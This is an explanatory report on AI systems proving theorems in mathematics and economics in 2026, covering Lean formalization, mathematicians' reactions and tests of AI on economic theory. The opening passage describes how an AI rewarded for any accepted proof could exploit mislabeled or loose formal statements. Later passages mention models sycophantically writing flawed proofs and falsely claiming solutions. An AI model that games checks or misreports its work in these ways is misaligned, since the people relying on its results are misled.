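This proof is valid, since 0 + 1 = 1, but Lean doesn't check whether the name `fermat_is_false` describes what was proved. An AI model that gets credit for any proof that passes could easily find loopholes like this one, and they would be much harder to spot in a more technical subject. A definition may be slightly too loose, or two assumptions may contradict each other, which makes any statement provable from them.

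Reading the statement is still far less work than reading the proof. The 199-page October paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has a nine-line formal statement. It takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share. Leech and colleagues conclude that the statement leaves little room for rigging, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Other problems need new definitions, which take expertise to judge. Yang–Mills theory was a problem of this kind, and the theorem OpenAI first offered for it was slightly too weak.

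On October 10, four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. The statements may have matched, but for most of the results, the label "formally proved" still depended on OpenAI's own translation of the problems into formal statements.

### Withdrawals and repairs

Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the October release came with complete Lean proofs, which is about 156 results if that is a share of the 372. Quanta Magazine later put the share at about a third, perhaps because it counted differently. OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. Until then, checking the other results depended on people reading them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, quotes OpenAI's warning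 that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

The first issue came up within a day, and on October 7 OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

A single wrong sign can invalidate the Jacobian counterexample. If the last minus sign in the formula for C were a plus, the determinant would be −8 at (1, 0, 1) but still −2 at (0, 0, −1/4). It would no longer be constant, so the map would not be a counterexample. Lean would have caught a mistake of this kind in any argument that someone had fully formalized.

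By October 10, OpenAI had logged three withdrawals and 14 repairs in the repository's history. If each correction concerns a different paper, that is about 2.4% of the 722. Leech and colleagues reasonably regard repairs on this scale as normal for frontier research. Andrew Wiles, for example, needed more than a year to fix the gap in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But 2.4% is only the minimum share of papers with errors, because readers had just four days to check hundreds of papers and probably started with the famous problems. An error in an obscure paper without a formal proof could go unnoticed for years.

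### Training on answers a computer can check

Automatic checking may also help explain why the models became so good at mathematics. Developers used to train models mostly by imitation. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes the common method at the time, which was to train a language model further on mathematical papers and web pages, and then on problems with detailed worked solutions. A model trained this way learns to write text that resembles a solution but may be wrong.

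In reinforcement learning, the model tries the same problem many times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Since no person has to read the attempts, developers can repeat this over an enormous number of problems. But an attempt that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess, or through two mistakes that cancel out, earns the same reward as a sound one. The method also requires a short answer to compare, which problems asking for a proof do not have.

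Lean fills this gap because it can check an entire proof. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early system in which each proof that Lean accepted became new training material, and the improved model went on to harder problems. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on a similar principle, with autoformalization supplying the training problems: a language model first translated a large number of ordinary problems into formal statements.

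Research problems are harder to grade unless someone has formalized them. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems from First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that these problems require complete arguments in specialized areas, and that it is hard to tell without an expert whether an attempt is correct.

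Training of this kind may have produced the results of 2026, since mathematics offers far more checkable exercises than most subjects, but the public evidence is thin. OpenAI did not explain in its October announcement how it had trained the model. Larger models, longer thinking time and better tools for agents all arrived over the same period, and nobody outside the companies can separate their effects. The model that solved the unit distance problem in May was general-purpose. Training on checkable answers might have taught it to prove things, or a broader gain in ability might have carried over to mathematics.

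### Correct proofs and proofs that people understand

The algebra above shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false, but a reader who has followed it probably still won't know why. The determinant comes out as −2 because many terms cancel, and the calculation doesn't show why they should.

Tao offers a reason in his post. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors have the same product. These pairs give the three colliding points. But as long as the linear factor's root stays apart from the other two, a small change to the pair cannot swap it with either of them, so the multiplication can be undone near any given pair. Five numbers describe a pair of factors. One equation keeps the roots apart and another fixes a coefficient of the cubic, which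 leaves a three-dimensional surface. Surprisingly, this surface is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify that by calculation, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Within about two months of the announcement, mathematicians could derive and extend a counterexample that had at first seemed mysterious. The day after the announcement, another mathematician, Gallagher, produced an infinite family of counterexamples, and on July 23 David Speyer explained them using the tangent lines of a curve. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, turned that idea into a general method. It gives counterexamples for any number of variables above two, and the number of inputs that typically share an output can be as large as one likes. In September, van den Essen (2026), who had written a book about the conjecture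 a quarter of a century earlier, gave a simpler method in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

The counterexample was easier to check because it fits in three lines. The formal proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge published in November, has 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it. A computer has also now checked the classification of finite simple groups, which no single person had ever fully understood, but the check does not help anyone understand it better. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can work through the major results AI has produced.

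## What happened to mathematicians

Mathematicians began arguing about what AI would do to their careers months before the October release. In April, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) explained why those careers depended so much on being first to prove a theorem. David Bessis had quit research more than 15 years earlier and founded a machine-learning company. He wrote that the best jobs in mathematics went to people who had proved the hardest theorems, that finding the right definitions earned no credit, and that explaining existing mathematics could even count against a mathematician.

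Bessis gives his own career as an example. He rates a pair of definitions, in a paper he never submitted to a journal, as his best work. They made a general theorem easy to state and prove, and other people later used the language of these definitions in a 700-page book. But his reputation came from a different paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture. The rush for credit could also hold mathematics back. Bessis once announced a result at the bottom of a conference slide without writing out the proof, and he thinks this left nobody else a reason to write it up.

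The same system helped committees decide whom to hire, because proving a hard theorem was good evidence that someone was a good mathematician. A theorem is much weaker evidence if a model could have proved it in an afternoon.

In April, Bessis described a disaster scenario in which an AI company spends billions of dollars and, within a year, produces a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof came seven months later and was almost nine times as long. Two days before it appeared, Bessis still expected a proof in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls the end of the old system both a disaster and a near-miracle.

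### The MIT survey

Graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after their doctorate) have the most at stake, because they don't have permanent jobs yet. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 of them from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students. The survey opened on September 17, nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and closed on October 8. Almost all the answers arrived before the October release.

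In the survey, 69.9% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, the commentator Romero (2026) read further figures off the survey's charts. The tenure-track jobs in the table are the usual route to a permanent professorship.

| Question | Worse | Better | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
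| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher | 266 |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier | 262 |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more | 263 |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it | 230 |

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They asked colleagues at other universities to send it to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't respond. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. If young mathematicians who thought they had become less likely to stay were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 54%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 44%, still a large minority.

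A drop from 90% to 85% also counts the same as a drop from 60% to zero, and respondents weren't asked for the cause. Some already found the job market depressing for other reasons. The survey can't show how many of the people who reported a lower chance of staying will leave.

Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the written comments, chosen at random. Some describe losses that had already happened. One respondent lost a modest result to another group that used AI. Another had avoided at least two projects for fear that a model would finish them first, and had been stuck for weeks on a third because it depended on an AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain clearly. A student visiting one research group heard about some unfinished work and then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Some respondents have become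 reluctant to share any unfinished work.

Other comments were about what might happen. One respondent estimated that AI would cost a twentieth as much as a postdoc, and feared that administrators would pay for AI instead. Another wondered how a hiring committee would recognize a good mathematician if AI could replicate the candidate's papers.

Some respondents were happier. One could read papers much faster because AI answered questions they used to save for meetings with an adviser. Another said AI had made their results stronger and quicker to get, and a third was relieved that the pressure to publish might ease. One respondent was getting more done but was more pessimistic about the future, because AI seemed likely to take over the remaining tasks within a year or two.

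### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration about AI companies' use of mathematics. Tao, one of the 25, posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

The signatories write that the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until, ideally, students could learn them from a textbook. Advisers also gave students problems to develop their skills. The signatories object that AI companies treat problems as benchmarks and often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. If no mathematicians take up the new ideas and pass them on, mathematics could gain many true statements but lose the understanding that was the point of proving them.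 The signatories do not reject AI, which they think could speed up real mathematical study.

More than 7,200 people had signed by September 16, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI. In one of the responses, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades. He finds it strange to blame machines for producing so efficiently what the profession asked for, and thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand a different reward system. Bessis's account of hiring supports him.

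In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) is puzzled that mathematicians aren't celebrating. They chose the problem themselves, offered a million dollars for the answer and never excluded computers. They had also worked on the problem for decades, so he thinks the search should already have produced most of its benefits. He adds that anyone can still ignore the solution and work on the problem. But people need an incentive to do that, as Gans half concedes. A student who spends two years on a solved problem may learn a lot but will have no new theorem to show a hiring committee. Gans is also wrong that nobody complained beforehand. In June the International Mathematical Union had already endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which called for action on the problems AI was causing in mathematics research.

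Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that there was a crisis but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians instead want to understand things so that they can solve problems. He did not want to tell them, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament. He also worried that the community might split into hostile camps.

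He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are all 6. He found that the gaps eventually become constant for every power, though this did not prove the theorem. When a teacher covered the topic years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

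Gowers suspects that most of the signatories worry less about individual understanding than about collective understanding. No mathematician has worked through every proof they rely on, but with older theorems they can usually find someone who has, and who can explain why the obvious approach fails or where else the method might work. One respondent to the MIT survey compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains. You can walk across and know that every plank is solid, but you have never touched the valley walls and don't know why the bridge had to be there.

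The loss of that community is still mostly a fear. Mathematicians took only about two months to work out much of the mathematics behind the Jacobian counterexample. But the October release gave them hundreds of results to understand at once, and if the survey is accurate, many of the people who would do that work are thinking about leaving.

Gowers's group at Cambridge has already lost one of its main motivations. The group studies how people find proofs, to get computers to do the same, but language models now find proofs without any of its insights. Gowers still thinks the question is worth studying.

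### Reactions to the October release

Two days after the October release, Proofs and Prompts began publishing short reactions from mathematicians, collected in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu looked at the section on group theory and found in it almost all the major open problems in his field. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as science fiction. Henry Bradford worried most that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

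Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, reacted most angrily. He argued that open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over generations and use to set long-term goals and measure progress, and that OpenAI had used up a large part of it without warning. He expected checking and understanding the proofs to take months. He also complained that the company named no authors and did not submit the papers to journals.

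Roman Sauer responded differently. He associates himself with one trick that has worked surprisingly often, and he was stunned that the model had used it, along with two papers that grew out of it, to solve two seemingly unrelated problems. He concluded that mathematicians should stop retreating to whatever they still regard as uniquely human and take a much broader view of what they do.

### The optimists

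At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, a fair number of mathematicians said AI had helped their research in limited ways and seemed to expect it to keep complementing them, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Some expected AI to surpass people at every mathematical task, but even they did not think this would make mathematics pointless. Plus Maths, an online magazine, reported that Tao compared the situation to the early twentieth century, when logicians found contradictions and limits in the foundations of mathematics. The field came out of that crisis stronger, and Tao thought it could again if mathematicians redefined their goals.

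Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote the other response to the declaration on Proofs and Prompts. He argues that mathematicians have always changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and that they routinely use theorems they have never fully worked through. In his view, formally checked AI proofs simply give them more to build on. He compares problem-solving to finding longitude at sea, which once took enormous skill and now takes a GPS receiver, a change nobody mourns. The comparison works well for people who need a result for some other purpose, but less well for people who became mathematicians because they enjoyed solving problems.

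In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) make the most practical version of the optimists' case. They expect AI to change mathematicians' work without making mathematicians obsolete. Mathematicians would interpret AI's results, repair and formalize the existing literature, and find better ways to explain it. Departments would judge job candidates by talks, discussion and oral examination as well as papers. This would help with the hiring problem, because a candidate who has to answer questions at a blackboard can't rely on a proof they don't understand. Etingof and Gerovitch published the plan the day before the October release and wrote that even if AI stopped improving, mathematicians could no longer work in the old way.

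An anonymous PhD student objected to Tao's similar proposal, which he calls Math 2.0, in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026). The student loves spending weeks failing to prove a lemma and did not go to graduate school to organize results that machines produced. Established mathematicians developed the judgment they now use to direct AI by struggling with hard problems, and the student asks how anyone will develop it if AI solves those problems instead. The student has decided to leave academia after finishing the doctorate.

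Optimists could answer that departments can still make students solve problems unaided, as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. The student had considered this and found it insufficient. It would preserve the training, but somebody would have to pay for it, and one survey respondent doubted that anyone would fund the explanation of AI's proofs on a large scale. AI might also take over the work the optimists want to keep. Plus Maths reported on a Fields Medal lecture in July whose speaker expected AI to become superhuman within a few years at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proofs.

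### What universities have done

So far, universities have made more recommendations than changes. CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a meeting at Harvard on September 17 and 18, where 24 mathematicians discussed doctoral training. Among other things, they recommended requiring students to learn to explain their work to the public as well as to other mathematicians before earning the degree. Individual departments will decide whether to adopt this requirement.

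In November, before the December 15 application deadline, Dartmouth College paused admissions to its mathematics PhD program for 2027–28 and said it would not review applications already submitted. The college said it paused admissions because it is reviewing the mathematics department, according to 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), a Chinese news report. It has not said when the review will end or when admissions will resume. Current students keep their funding.

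AI may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much. D'Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, notes that Dartmouth is trying to cut its spending by $50 million. An unnamed professor in the department first blamed falling federal support for theoretical research and the administration's change of priorities, then added that AI was undermining the traditional way of training mathematicians. The professor estimated that each doctorate costs $500,000 or more over five years. The program usually admits seven to nine students a year, so by that estimate skipping one class saves at least $3.5 million to $4.5 million.

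Money was already tight at other universities. A survey published by the Association of American Universities in July, well before the Navier–Stokes result, found that 55 American research universities had admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all subjects for fall 2026 than the year before. George Washington University also paused admissions to five doctoral programs, including mathematics, for 2026–27 to make sure it could pay its existing students. Its mathematics department now says it will offer fully funded places again in the fall 2027 admissions cycle.

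## Tests of AI on economic theory

Economic theorists also publish theorems, so a model that can solve open problems in mathematics should be able to help with theirs. Several researchers tested this in 2026. Most of the tests took place between May and August and used models that are no longer the strongest.

### Four papers with known errors

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Toda, an economist at Emory University, asked AI models to check four published papers that he believed contained errors. He had helped to find or correct each error, and had co-written one of the papers. Three of the papers are about asset bubbles, in which an asset's price is higher than the present value of its future dividends.

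The most famous of the papers, published in 1985 by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, has more than 2,000 citations. In one proposition, Tirole claimed that a bubble must exist under certain conditions. To prove it, he assumed that there was no bubble and looked for a contradiction. Without a bubble, the asset's value per person shrinks to nothing, so the economy should behave more and more like one without the asset. Tirole concluded that the interest rate must settle at the level it would have in an economy without the asset. But the rate could instead rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks towards zero, and Toda and his coauthor Pham built an example where the proposition fails. Nobody had published the error in 40 years.

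Toda questioned the models in stages. He first asked whether the proposition's proof was correct. If a model said yes, he asked why the doubtful step followed, as a puzzled reader might. Then he stated the objection outright and usually asked for a counterexample. As a last resort, he supplied part or all of the published correction.

Every model initially endorsed Tirole's result. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a free model, kept producing plausible arguments for it until Toda uploaded his own paper. Refine, a service that charges $50 to review a paper, agreed after several exchanges that the proof was incomplete and then sketched a counterexample. Claude Opus 4.8 also changed its answer, but its counterexample broke one of the proposition's assumptions, even though Toda had given it the right formula to start from. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did best. It first described the result as correct but the proof as not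 fully rigorous. After one pointed question, it identified the real gap, and a few prompts later it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

A model could also have reproduced an answer from its training data. For the ChatGPT Pro test on Tirole's paper, Toda switched off web search and the memory of earlier conversations. He ran the test on May 29, the same month a journal published the correction, but a draft had been online since July 2025. Toda is reasonably confident that the model derived its counterexample independently, because it differs from the published one. The two formulas are similar, however. The correction assumes that capital k produces output of Ak log(1 + 1/k), and ChatGPT's family of formulas includes Ak log(1/k), which is almost the same when k is small. A good mathematician could find such a formula independently or by adapting the one in the draft.

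### A step that looks obvious and is false

Part of the argument in Narayana Kocherlakota's 1992 paper on bubbles and debt concerns a sequence of numbers, one for each period, that never settles down to a limit. The error is the claim that such a sequence must keep jumping by more than some fixed amount from one period to the next.

A sequence whose steps shrink to zero may never settle, even though it seems bound to. One example is sin √t, with the angle in radians. Since √t grows without limit, the sequence swings between −1 and 1 forever. But √t grows more and more slowly, increasing by less than 1/(2√t) between period t and period t + 1. The sine of an angle never changes by more than the angle itself does, so each step of the sequence is also smaller than 1/(2√t).

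| Around period | Largest possible step | Periods needed to swing from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | about 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | about 640 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | about 6,300 |

If b is 0.01, for example, no step after period 2,500 is large enough. A sequence without a limit must repeatedly move at least some minimum distance, but each move can take any number of periods. The proposition itself was true, and Kocherlakota and Toda published a correct proof in 2023.

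Gemini called the original proof sound and, when challenged, defended the false step. It produced the counterexample sin √t only after Toda suggested that the steps might shrink to zero. Claude also had to be challenged. ChatGPT Pro found the error on the first prompt, gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), and repaired the proof more elegantly, in Toda's opinion, than he and Kocherlakota had.

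### How much help the models needed

The other two papers are Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang's from 2018, on stock-price bubbles, and John Stachurski and Toda's from 2019, on the distribution of wealth. Toda used Refine only on the first paper because of its price, and he switched to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for the last one.

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
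| Tirole | Accepted the error only after seeing the correction | Accepted the gap after several challenges | Found the gap after one pointed question |
| Kocherlakota | Accepted the error after two challenges | Accepted the error after a challenge | Found the error at the first prompt |
| Miao and Wang | Said the model had a bubble | Said at once that it had none in the standard sense | Said at once that it had none in the standard sense |
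| Stachurski and Toda | Accepted the gap after a challenge | Accepted the gap after a challenge | Found key gaps at the first prompt |

Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That is a fair summary of the Tirole test, but it understates how ChatGPT Pro did on two other papers, where it found the gaps after Toda told it only which proof to check. However, corrections to both papers had been public for years, and naming the proof is already a hint, because a referee has to decide which of a paper's many steps to doubt.

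The question about Miao and Wang's paper gave away even more. It quoted their claim, mentioned the standard definition of a bubble and asked whether their model met it. In the model, a stock's price is a part that depends on the firm's capital plus an extra term, which Miao and Wang call a bubble. Toda and a coauthor argue that the price never exceeds the present value of dividends. Miao and Wang have published a reply, so it's debatable whether their claim is an error.

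A bigger problem is that Toda tested no papers he believed to be correct, so the experiment can't show how often the models raise false alarms. A model that objected to every proof would have done very well. Refine's first report on Tirole's paper flagged several issues, none of which looked serious to Toda.

Ten reviewers and advisers at four journals evaluated Stachurski and Toda's paper, and Toda thinks none of them read the proof. He expects a competent person using ChatGPT Pro to check the logic of a theory paper better than a typical referee.

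### Attempts on open problems

The largest count of AI attempts to answer open questions near economics comes from operations research, which uses mathematical models to set prices, allocate resources and match riders with drivers. Chicago Booth's *Unlocking the Math Behind Better Decisions* describes a project by Rad Niazadeh and Pranav Nuti, who built a team of AI agents from off-the-shelf models. The agents collected the open questions from every paper *Mathematics of Operations Research* had published in three years. Some agents then searched for existing answers, while others proposed solutions or checked those solutions for gaps.

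The agents extracted 132 problems and solved 26, or about 20%, without human help. They made partial progress on more than 100 others, which leaves at most five with none, so the bar for partial progress was probably low. Niazadeh and Nuti also review the solutions themselves. The first one they fully checked, about the fair division of resources, was correct. Nuti said the models were especially good at finding counterexamples, whereas people tend to look for evidence for an idea they are trying to prove.

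The 20% is higher than the 6% of problems that OpenAI's model fully solved in October, but these problems were probably much easier. A question at the end of a recent paper may be open only because nobody has spent a month on it. Chicago Booth says the project keeps a public record of every attempt, including failures, which makes its success rate easier to interpret than a list of successes.

Google Research's *AI-Driven Research in Econ-CS* (2026) lists the talks at a July workshop in Rome on economics and computation, a field that studies markets, auctions and voting with the tools of computer science. Yang Cai and colleagues presented a new bound for trade between one seller and one buyer when chance decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They found it using an AI-guided evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Sara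 Fish of Harvard presented progress made with AI on choosing menus of public goods. The organizers required human authors to check and vouch for their results. They selected talks for significance and novelty, so we can't infer from the programme how often AI succeeds.

The organizers also collected more than 20 open problems from leading researchers as a test for future models (Dütting and Paes Leme, 2026, *AI-Driven Research in EconCS Tutorial*). Dütting and Paes Leme told the audience that AI was most useful for statements that the right mathematician would already know how to prove, and that truly open problems were significantly harder. They also warned that sycophancy can lead a model to write a plausible but entirely flawed proof.

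*More on AI and math*, a blog post by a researcher whom the organizers had asked for problems, describes what happened with two of them, both open since at least 2015. One was to find an efficient way to compute the best rules for a group decision when the participants' payments must balance. The other was to compute an equilibrium in simple security games, in which a defender protects targets against an attacker.

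ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved neither problem. At first it couldn't open the file containing the first one, so it guessed the problem and spent a long time on a different one that the researcher's group had solved years before. Once it had the right problem, it made about as much progress as the researcher would have expected from a very competent PhD student in a week. It also didn't falsely claim a solution, which earlier models had often done. According to an update to the post, the main variant of the first problem has since been solved.

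### Newer models and the October release

By August the models were stronger. Markus' Academy's *AI for Economic Theorists & Mathematicians Mini-Series* (2026) summarizes talks by Pietro Ortoleva and Fedor Sandomirskiy, two economic theorists at Princeton. Sandomirskiy and his coauthors had worked on a conjecture for a year, and neither GPT-5.6 Pro nor Claude Fable had solved it. He then ran Sol Ultra, which can put many agents on one problem, for 15 hours. Agents stuck for an hour could write down what was blocking them and pass it to a better model. The run settled the conjecture. This is a single success, but it suggests that the failures of May and June are weak evidence of what models can do now.

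OpenAI's October release used a still stronger model and contains some results close to economics. *OpenAI Math Collection*, which covers 103 of the 372 results, lists at least three of these. One is a faster method for solving several kinds of two-player games. Another concerns PPAD, a class of computing problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

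The third is a prophet inequality, which compares someone who must accept or reject offers as they arrive with a prophet who knows them all in advance. Suppose the first offer is $1 for certain, and the second is $100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. You get $1 on average whether you take the first offer or wait for the second. A prophet would wait only when the $100 was coming, and would average $1.99. Economists use such comparisons to judge how much a seller loses by posting simple prices instead of running the best possible auction. OpenAI's result covers a harder case, in which the person choosing doesn't know the odds and has seen only one earlier example of each offer.

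Economic theorists spend much of their time on less precise work than these three questions. According to Markus' Academy, Ortoleva contrasts mathematicians, who try to prove a conjecture, with economists, who use a model to illustrate a mechanism. If a theorem fails, an economist can change the assumptions until the model delivers the insight with assumptions that are still defensible. He says frontier AI models can reliably prove the results in a typical economic model, which makes each attempt faster. He also thinks economists underuse AI for sketching models. They could, for example, ask it for three minimal models of a vague intuition and what is fragile about each. Sandomirskiy adds that it's hard to test whether AI is creative at this, because economists disagree about which models are good.

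*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an attempt to do theory this way, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the arguments and GPT-5.5 as a hostile checker. The problem was whether a designer could use prices to deter people from manipulating a system. Checking caught errors, but the paper reports that economically significant results are still beyond reach, and that the output that looked most finished was the least verified. The evidence is limited to one worked example, using models from the same generation as Toda's.

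### Economic theory in Lean

When a language model finds no error in a proof, that is little evidence that the proof is correct, as Tirole's paper showed. *EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) therefore uses AI to translate whole papers into Lean. A researcher gives a paper to an agent, which formalizes the paper's definitions, theorems and proofs. The agent puts the formal statements in a short separate file so that a person can compare them with the paper. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription, or roughly $50.

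By July, Garg had formalized 20 papers completely and four partly, in nearly a million lines of Lean. Fourteen of the 20 were his own. The other six include David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on matching students with colleges, a classic of economic theory. Two of the four partly formalized papers needed results about computational complexity that Lean's libraries didn't yet contain. The project, since renamed *Applied Modeling Lib*, now lists 38 complete papers, three partial ones and about 2.4 million lines.

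Much of the shared code in Garg's library, including its definitions, has had no human review. A separate library with the same original name, *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses a slower method in which human experts in Lean write the main definitions and statements, and AI helps with the proofs. Researchers had already formalized some basic game theory, voting theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for self-interested participants.

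The startup Axiom Math is building another library, EconLib, and started with Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Aumann proved that two people who start from the same beliefs can't agree to disagree. If each knows the other's current estimate of a probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different information.

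While formalizing the proof, Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved, according to Fortune. Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who worked on the project, asked his colleagues about it, and they told him that it made sense and that Aumann knew it. Fortune describes a great deal of later economics, including work behind US merger guidelines, as resting on foundations nobody had formally examined. The theorem survived, however, so the discovery was less alarming than that description suggests. Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that the proof now exists in Lean. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains the files and states that people cleaned up the final version by hand.

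Other libraries cover more ground, but not every result they count is in economics or fully proved. *EconLib4*, which is unrelated to Axiom's project despite the name, lists 253 theorems, some of them in cryptography and information theory. *formal-mathfin*, a library of mathematical finance, lists 804 results, 766 of them as fully proved, and labels another 19 as proving less than the results they are named after.

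Formalization would have exposed the false step in Kocherlakota's proof. But the argument over Miao and Wang's paper is about whether the extra term in the stock price should be called a bubble, and economists would still have to decide that after Lean had checked every equation in the model.

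## Tests of AI doing empirical research

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but no program can confirm an estimate of a policy's effect, because the true effect is unknown. Researchers therefore test AI on empirical economics indirectly, by comparing an AI agent's estimates with those of human economists or by asking another AI model which of two papers is better.

### One question for people and AI agents

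In a 2026 Federal Reserve working paper, the economist Serafin Grundl compared three AI agents with 146 teams of human researchers. They all had to estimate how DACA, a US immigration program, affected full-time employment. DACA began in 2012 and gives some people who came to the country as children, and who have no legal status, temporary protection from deportation and permission to work.

According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), the people and the agents received the same data and instructions. They did three tasks, with less freedom each time. In the first, they could design the whole study themselves. In the second, they had to follow a set research design but still made many choices. In the third, they received a cleaned dataset and strict rules.

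The freedom matters because two careful economists can differ on small choices and get different answers without either making a mistake. DACA was open only to people who were under 31 on June 15, 2012, so a researcher might compare people slightly below the age limit with people slightly above it, before and after the program began. The researcher still has to decide how many years on either side of the limit to include, how many hours a week count as full-time, and what to do about people who were in school.

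The median estimates of the agents and the human teams were generally similar, according to Grundl's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). Separate runs of the AI models gave quite different estimates, so an economist who reports the result of a single run is relying partly on luck. The most extreme human estimates were farther from the middle than the agents' were. Marginal Revolution suggests that the agents may have hallucinated less than the people. That's possible, but an extreme estimate can come from an unusual but defensible design as well as from a coding mistake, and we can't tell which from the spread alone.

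### Why agreement does not make an estimate right

Each researcher's estimate is the true effect, plus any error that all the researchers share, plus an error unique to that researcher. Taking the median of many estimates tends to cancel out the individual errors but not the shared one.

In an invented example, full-time employment without DACA would have risen by 3 percentage points among people just young enough to qualify, because they were still gaining experience, and by 1 point among people just too old. DACA adds 2 points for the younger group, so its rate rises by 5 points while the older group's rises by 1. A thousand teams that compared these two increases would agree on an effect of about 4 points, twice the true one.

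AI agents could easily share such an error with people, since the models learned econometrics from what people have written. Grundl's result is good evidence that agents can do this kind of task about as a typical economist would, but it doesn't show that DACA had the effect the agents and economists agree on.

In a similar experiment in finance, even the median estimates of AI and people sometimes differed. Huang, Menkveld and Yu's *AI “Errors”* (2026) built on an earlier project in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in futures on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large European companies. One hypothesis was that clients' share of trading volume had not changed over time. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each hypothesis, Menkveld (2026) compares 158 AI estimates with the 164 human ones.

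The AI estimates were typically closer together than the human ones. On the hypotheses that required more choices, their median also differed from the human median, mainly because of how the AI measured a trend. If a quantity goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100 over three years, a straight line fitted to the three values is flat, so the trend is zero. But the yearly changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25%. GPT-5.2 mostly fitted a straight line, while the human teams split more evenly between methods.

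In this example the straight line gives the more sensible answer, because the quantity ended where it started. Huang and colleagues call every departure from human practice an "AI error", but they acknowledge that some may undo human mistakes.

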